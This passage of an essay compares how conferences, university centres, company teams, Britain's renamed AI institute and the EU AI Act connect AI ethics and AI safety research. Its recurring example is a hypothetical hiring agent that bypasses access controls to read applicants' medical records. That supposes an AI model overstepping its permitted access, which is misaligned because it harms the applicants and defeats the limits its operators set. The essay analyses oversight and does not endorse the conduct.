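Roytburg and Miller praise the association but complain that even its call for papers tended to put safety and ethics topics in separate tracks. One session in 2026 fits their description. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a panel on human values and social norms where speakers presented an index of AI and human rights, another of AI and democratic values, and a review of trends in AI governance. A researcher who studies hidden goals might have had little reason to attend. But the same conference had an AIMII Workshop on AI, manipulation and the integrity of information, which started from a problem that both fields study. It accepted short talks and posters, so newcomers could take part without a finished paper. These are two sessions out of many, and a full comparison would need the attendance lists.

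The association gets part of its money from the Future of Life Institute, which is on the long-term risk side of the old dispute. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) announces a grant of $1.85 million, and a 2026 page with the same title announces another of $1.95 million. Both grants are for general support, so the association can choose how to spend them, and there is no public sign that the institute has tried to influence the programme. However, an ethics researcher who wanted to criticise the institute at the conference might reasonably wonder how much the association depends on it. A similar grant from a foundation that funds AI ethics would ease that concern more than a promise of neutrality would.

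### Testing the proposals for joint venues

Roytburg and Miller want the two fields to share benchmarks, conference tracks and reviewers. Their example of a shared benchmark would test whether a model both resists jailbreaking (prompts designed to bypass its safeguards) and treats different groups fairly. They hope this would make researchers face the trade-off between the two.

That depends on how the benchmark reports the results. Suppose one model resists 98% of attacks but refuses harmless requests in a minority dialect 20 percentage points more often than other harmless requests. A second model resists 90% of attacks, with a gap of only 2 points. If fairness is scored as 100 minus the gap, the first model scores 98 for robustness and 80 for fairness, and the second scores 90 and 98. With equal weights, the second model has the higher average, 94 to 89. The first ranks higher if robustness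 counts for more than about 69% of the total. A single score would therefore settle the dispute over priorities through weights in a formula that few people read. Publishing both scores, with a minimum for each, would be better, although someone would still have to choose the minimums.

A shared benchmark could also fail as some safety benchmarks already have. In 2024, Ren and colleagues found that many such benchmarks mostly measure a model's capabilities, which lets a company present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. Leclerc says in *Closing the Gap* that ethics researchers used this finding to dismiss safety research, while safety researchers used it to ask for better benchmarks, and that neither side proposed building them together. He doesn't count these reactions, but the finding would have been a natural starting point for joint work.

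Roytburg and Miller's second proposal is to create tracks, workshops and meetings of doctoral students that require technical and social scientists to write together. This requirement has the same weakness as the AIES committee. It would admit a computer scientist and a sociologist who have studied hiring bias together for ten years, but exclude a technical safety researcher and a technical fairness researcher, who may never have met. A rule about authors also encourages people to add a co-author at the last minute just to qualify. It would be more useful to ask for papers on a problem that needs both fields and let researchers choose their co-authors.

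The second proposal also includes mixed review panels, whose drawbacks depend on how reviewers behave. In an invented example, three reviewers vote on each paper and the majority decides. Each reviewer approves 80% of good papers from her own field, 40% of good papers from the other field, and 60% of good papers that combine the two.

| Panel | Chance for a good specialist paper | Chance for a good joint paper |
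|---|---|---|
| Three reviewers from the specialist's own field | 90% | 65% |
| Two from that field, one from the other | 77% | 65% |
| One from that field, two from the other | 54% | 65% |

In this example, mixing the panel lowers specialist papers' chances of acceptance without improving the joint paper's, which is the dilution that defenders of separate fields fear. The joint paper would do better if reviewers on a mixed panel trusted each other's judgment on the half they don't know. If that raised each reviewer's chance of approving the paper to 75%, its chance of acceptance would rise to 84%. A mixed panel might also catch mistakes that one field's reviewers would miss, such as a safety test that uses a discredited measure of fairness. Using mixed panels only for a joint track would keep most of these benefits without putting specialist papers at risk.

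Roytburg and Miller's third proposal is for the fields to share methods. Interpretability could help with audits for bias, and the techniques that ethics researchers use to involve the public in design could help decide which human values an AI system should follow. Leclerc thinks nobody would fund this. He gives the example of a researcher who wants to use interpretability to find out how a language model represents race. He argues that this project sounds too much like social justice for safety funders and too technical for ethics funders, so the researcher has to disguise half of it to get a grant.

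This is plausible, but "nobody" is too strong. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's study of how to bridge the fields had support from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, and from British public research funding. Leclerc's better idea is that ethics researchers should have their own technical tools. They could then look inside models without having to trust, or even talk to, the safety researchers who developed the methods. He acknowledges that some ethics researchers would see even this as a way of making their work look like somebody else's.

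### Neighbours in Cambridge, a closure in Oxford

Cambridge has linked research on long-term risk and the ethics of AI without merging them. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), founded in 2012, studies threats to humanity from AI, pandemics and other sources. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence opened in 2016 with a ten-year grant of £10 million and studies the present and future effects of AI. The philosopher Huw Price helped found both centres, and several researchers have worked at both. In 2023 the university placed them, with a third centre, under a new Institute for Technology and Humanity as distinct units.

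Several of the best-known attempts to connect the fields came from these two centres. Cave directed the Leverhulme centre when he and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who had run CSER, wrote *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. Whittlestone worked at the Leverhulme centre when she and Prunkl proposed their four scales, and Maas was at CSER when he and Stix wrote about incompletely theorised agreements. The centres' closeness may have encouraged this work, or people who already wanted to connect the fields may have chosen to go to Cambridge. The papers discuss how the fields relate and do not report tests of AI systems. Such tests need computing power and access to models that a university centre seldom has.

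Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, with the Faculty of Philosophy as its host. According to the institute's closing statement, the faculty stopped it from raising money or hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In its final report, the researcher Anders Sandberg blamed a clash between a fast-moving institute and the slow rules around it. He wrote that it had once taken 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

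This is one side's account. The university said only that it regularly considers the best structures for its research. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a racist email he sent in the 1990s, which may have made the institute harder to defend, but the hiring freeze had by then lasted more than two years. The faculty also houses the Institute for Ethics in AI, which has joined the IASEAI, so it was not opposed to research on AI.

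Poor fit is therefore a reasonable explanation, though the institute's subject may have mattered less than how it worked. It hired mathematicians, engineers and others who would not have become philosophy lecturers, and it relied on donors who wanted quick results. The Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside the institute, had left the university in 2021 to become independent, and it survived. A joint centre for the two fields could have the same trouble if its host understood the staff from only one of them.

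### Building a field outside the universities

Much of AI safety research has left academia in the same way. Transformer describes non-profit organisations and training programmes where young researchers can find a mentor, a grant and an audience without a university post. Applications to the MATS training programme rose about twentyfold in three years. Researchers outside universities can work faster, use more computing power, and study questions that most academics had until recently regarded as "very fringe", in Krueger's words.

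The same closeness also causes problems. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been recruiting for a new team, said it was "so much easier" to take someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Many of the researchers, funders and company staff in the San Francisco area are also friends, housemates or former colleagues. A founder and several researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, came from the companies that make them. They know what to look for, but they may find it hard to accuse former colleagues of negligence. Transformer's criticism is somewhat more credible because its main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also one of the largest funders of the system Transformer criticises.

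In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examined four places where the AI safety community forms its beliefs: web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A newcomer reads on a forum that the risk is urgent, gets advice on a career in reducing it, and may then enter a competition whose judges share that view. Later newcomers read the winning entries.

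This could explain how a community might become more confident without new evidence. It does not show that the community is wrong, since doctors also train their successors and award each other prizes. Regular criticism from people who have nothing to gain by agreeing protects a field from its own enthusiasm, and AI safety has had less of it than most sciences. It is hard to say whether AI ethics has had more. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that hardly anyone has studied AI ethics in this way, so the comparison may make AI ethics look better than it should.

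### Teams inside companies

Companies can join the two fields more closely than any university can, because researchers from both can work on the same model before its release. Companies can also end the arrangement without outside approval.

Google parted with both leaders of its ethical AI team before it published research that joins the two fields. In December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who led the team with Margaret Mitchell, left after a dispute over whether she could publish "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". She says Google fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later and placed the team under a new manager. In 2024, Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report of more than 250 pages that covers misaligned goals as well as manipulation, privacy and unequal access. A large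 company can evidently produce joint research after a serious dispute with its ethicists, although a general report on future assistants is less awkward for its managers than criticism of a current product.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Spreading specialists through a company can put them closer to design decisions, but it also leaves nobody responsible for raising objections about their subject as a whole.

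Anthropic kept separate teams for alignment and for societal impacts, but such teams can share tools. The societal impacts researchers built Clio, which summarises how people use the company's chatbot without anyone having to read individual conversations, and the company also used it to find networks of accounts that were misusing the chatbot. In March 2026, Anthropic brought the societal impacts team together with its economists and the team that tests models for dangerous capabilities, in a unit called the Anthropic Institute, while alignment research stayed outside. This division between research on what AI does to the world and research on how to make a model behave is quite different from the one between AI ethics and AI safety.

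Microsoft's ethics team shows that where a team sits in a company matters as much as whether it exists. In March 2023 Microsoft closed its ethics and society team, which had helped designers apply the company's principles to products, but kept a central office that writes the rules. According to the newsletter Platformer, the team had shrunk from about thirty people in 2020 to seven. Microsoft still employed people to work on responsible AI, but designers had lost the colleagues who used to sit in their meetings.

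In both fields, employers can restrict what researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff checked research papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments concerned appearances. Another former researcher there said claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its dangers. These sources are anonymous and describe one company, but their experience resembles Gebru's. A joint team would have the same problem unless its contract guaranteed its right to publish.

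### A renamed institute in Britain

The British government created the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models. Its first plans covered dangerous capabilities and loss of control as well as effects on society. For a little over a year, one public body could in principle test a model for the concerns of both fields.

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also set up a team with the Home Office to study the criminal use of AI. The United States also dropped "safety" from its own institute's name a few months later.

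The change confirmed part of what critics in both fields had feared. "Safety" had been broad enough to include discrimination, and a minister could narrow it again with one announcement. Research on extreme risks kept its place, despite the common worry that a broad remit would crowd it out. The institute also kept working on some social questions, and its December 2025 report on trends in frontier AI included a survey of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support. Officials seem to have removed the politically contentious subjects and kept others that AI ethics researchers care about.

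Britain's other bodies that deal with discrimination, including the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the data protection regulator, kept their powers when the institute changed its name. But neither of these two has the institute's arrangements with AI companies for testing models before release, so the government's work on bias is separated from its best access to advanced models.

### The European Union's AI Act

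The EU's AI Act covers both fields' concerns. It defines "systemic risk" as the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Under this definition, both discrimination by a widely used model and loss of control can be systemic risks. The law presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

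The code of practice that independent experts wrote for the European Commission in 2025 separates the two subjects. It tells companies how to meet their duties for general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk, and requires every such company to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. An early draft also listed large-scale discrimination. The final code instead mentions fundamental rights among the things to consider when looking for other risks, which gives companies much more room to decide that they have nothing to report.

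The Act addresses discrimination in hiring mainly in another part, its rules for high-risk systems. Once these rules apply, makers of hiring tools will have to manage the risks their tools pose to fundamental rights. Public bodies and some private organisations will also have to assess the effect on those rights before they use such a system, but ordinary private employers will not. National authorities will enforce most of these rules, while the Commission's AI Office supervises the general-purpose models.

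The law does link the two parts by requiring the company that makes a general-purpose model to inform companies that build products on it about the model's abilities and limits. A firm that makes a hiring agent should therefore learn about known weaknesses in the underlying model. It will not learn about a weakness that nobody looked for, such as a tendency to bypass access controls to read applicants' medical records.

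### Comparing the forms

The entries in this table are judgements, and each row rests on only one or two cases.

| Arrangement | Independence | Shared knowledge | Exposure to political change | Problems between the fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conferences and forums | High from each other, varied from companies and donors | Low | Low | Poor |
| IASEAI | Good from companies, less clear from its main known donor | Moderate, and lower where tracks divide people | Low | Good in workshops that start from a problem |
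| Neighbouring centres in Cambridge | High while grants last and the university is content | High for ideas, low for access to models | Low | Good for policy, weak for testing |
| Teams inside one company | Low | Potentially the highest | Low from governments, high from managers | Good, if someone has the job of looking |
| A single public institute, as in Britain | High from companies, low from ministers | High within its remit | High | Good until the remit narrows |
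| One law with separate duties, as in the EU | High from companies, though they help to shape the details | Moderate, through required documents | Moderate, since changing a law takes longer than changing a remit | Partial |

In most of these cases, independence and shared knowledge are hard to combine. The company teams can see training data, failed tests and the next model, but they work for people who want to sell it. The Cambridge centres can speak freely but can't closely examine the systems they discuss. Britain's institute came nearest to having both, since it could test models from several companies without being paid by them, but it depended on ministers.

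Work on a subject is also less likely to end all at once when separate bodies do it. Cambridge's centres carried on after Oxford's institute closed, and when Britain's institute stopped working on bias, the equality regulator continued to work on it. But somebody has to connect what the separate bodies know.

These institutions would differ in how they handled the hiring agent that reads medical records. A conference would hear of the problem only after someone had found it. In the company, probably only a manager who had asked for a combined test would connect the forbidden access with the rejected applicants. Britain's institute could discover that the model can bypass controls, but would now have little reason to check whether disabled applicants suffered as a result. A European regulator could demand records from the makers of both the model and the agent, but only if an applicant's complaint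 or an inspector's lucky question had given it a reason to.
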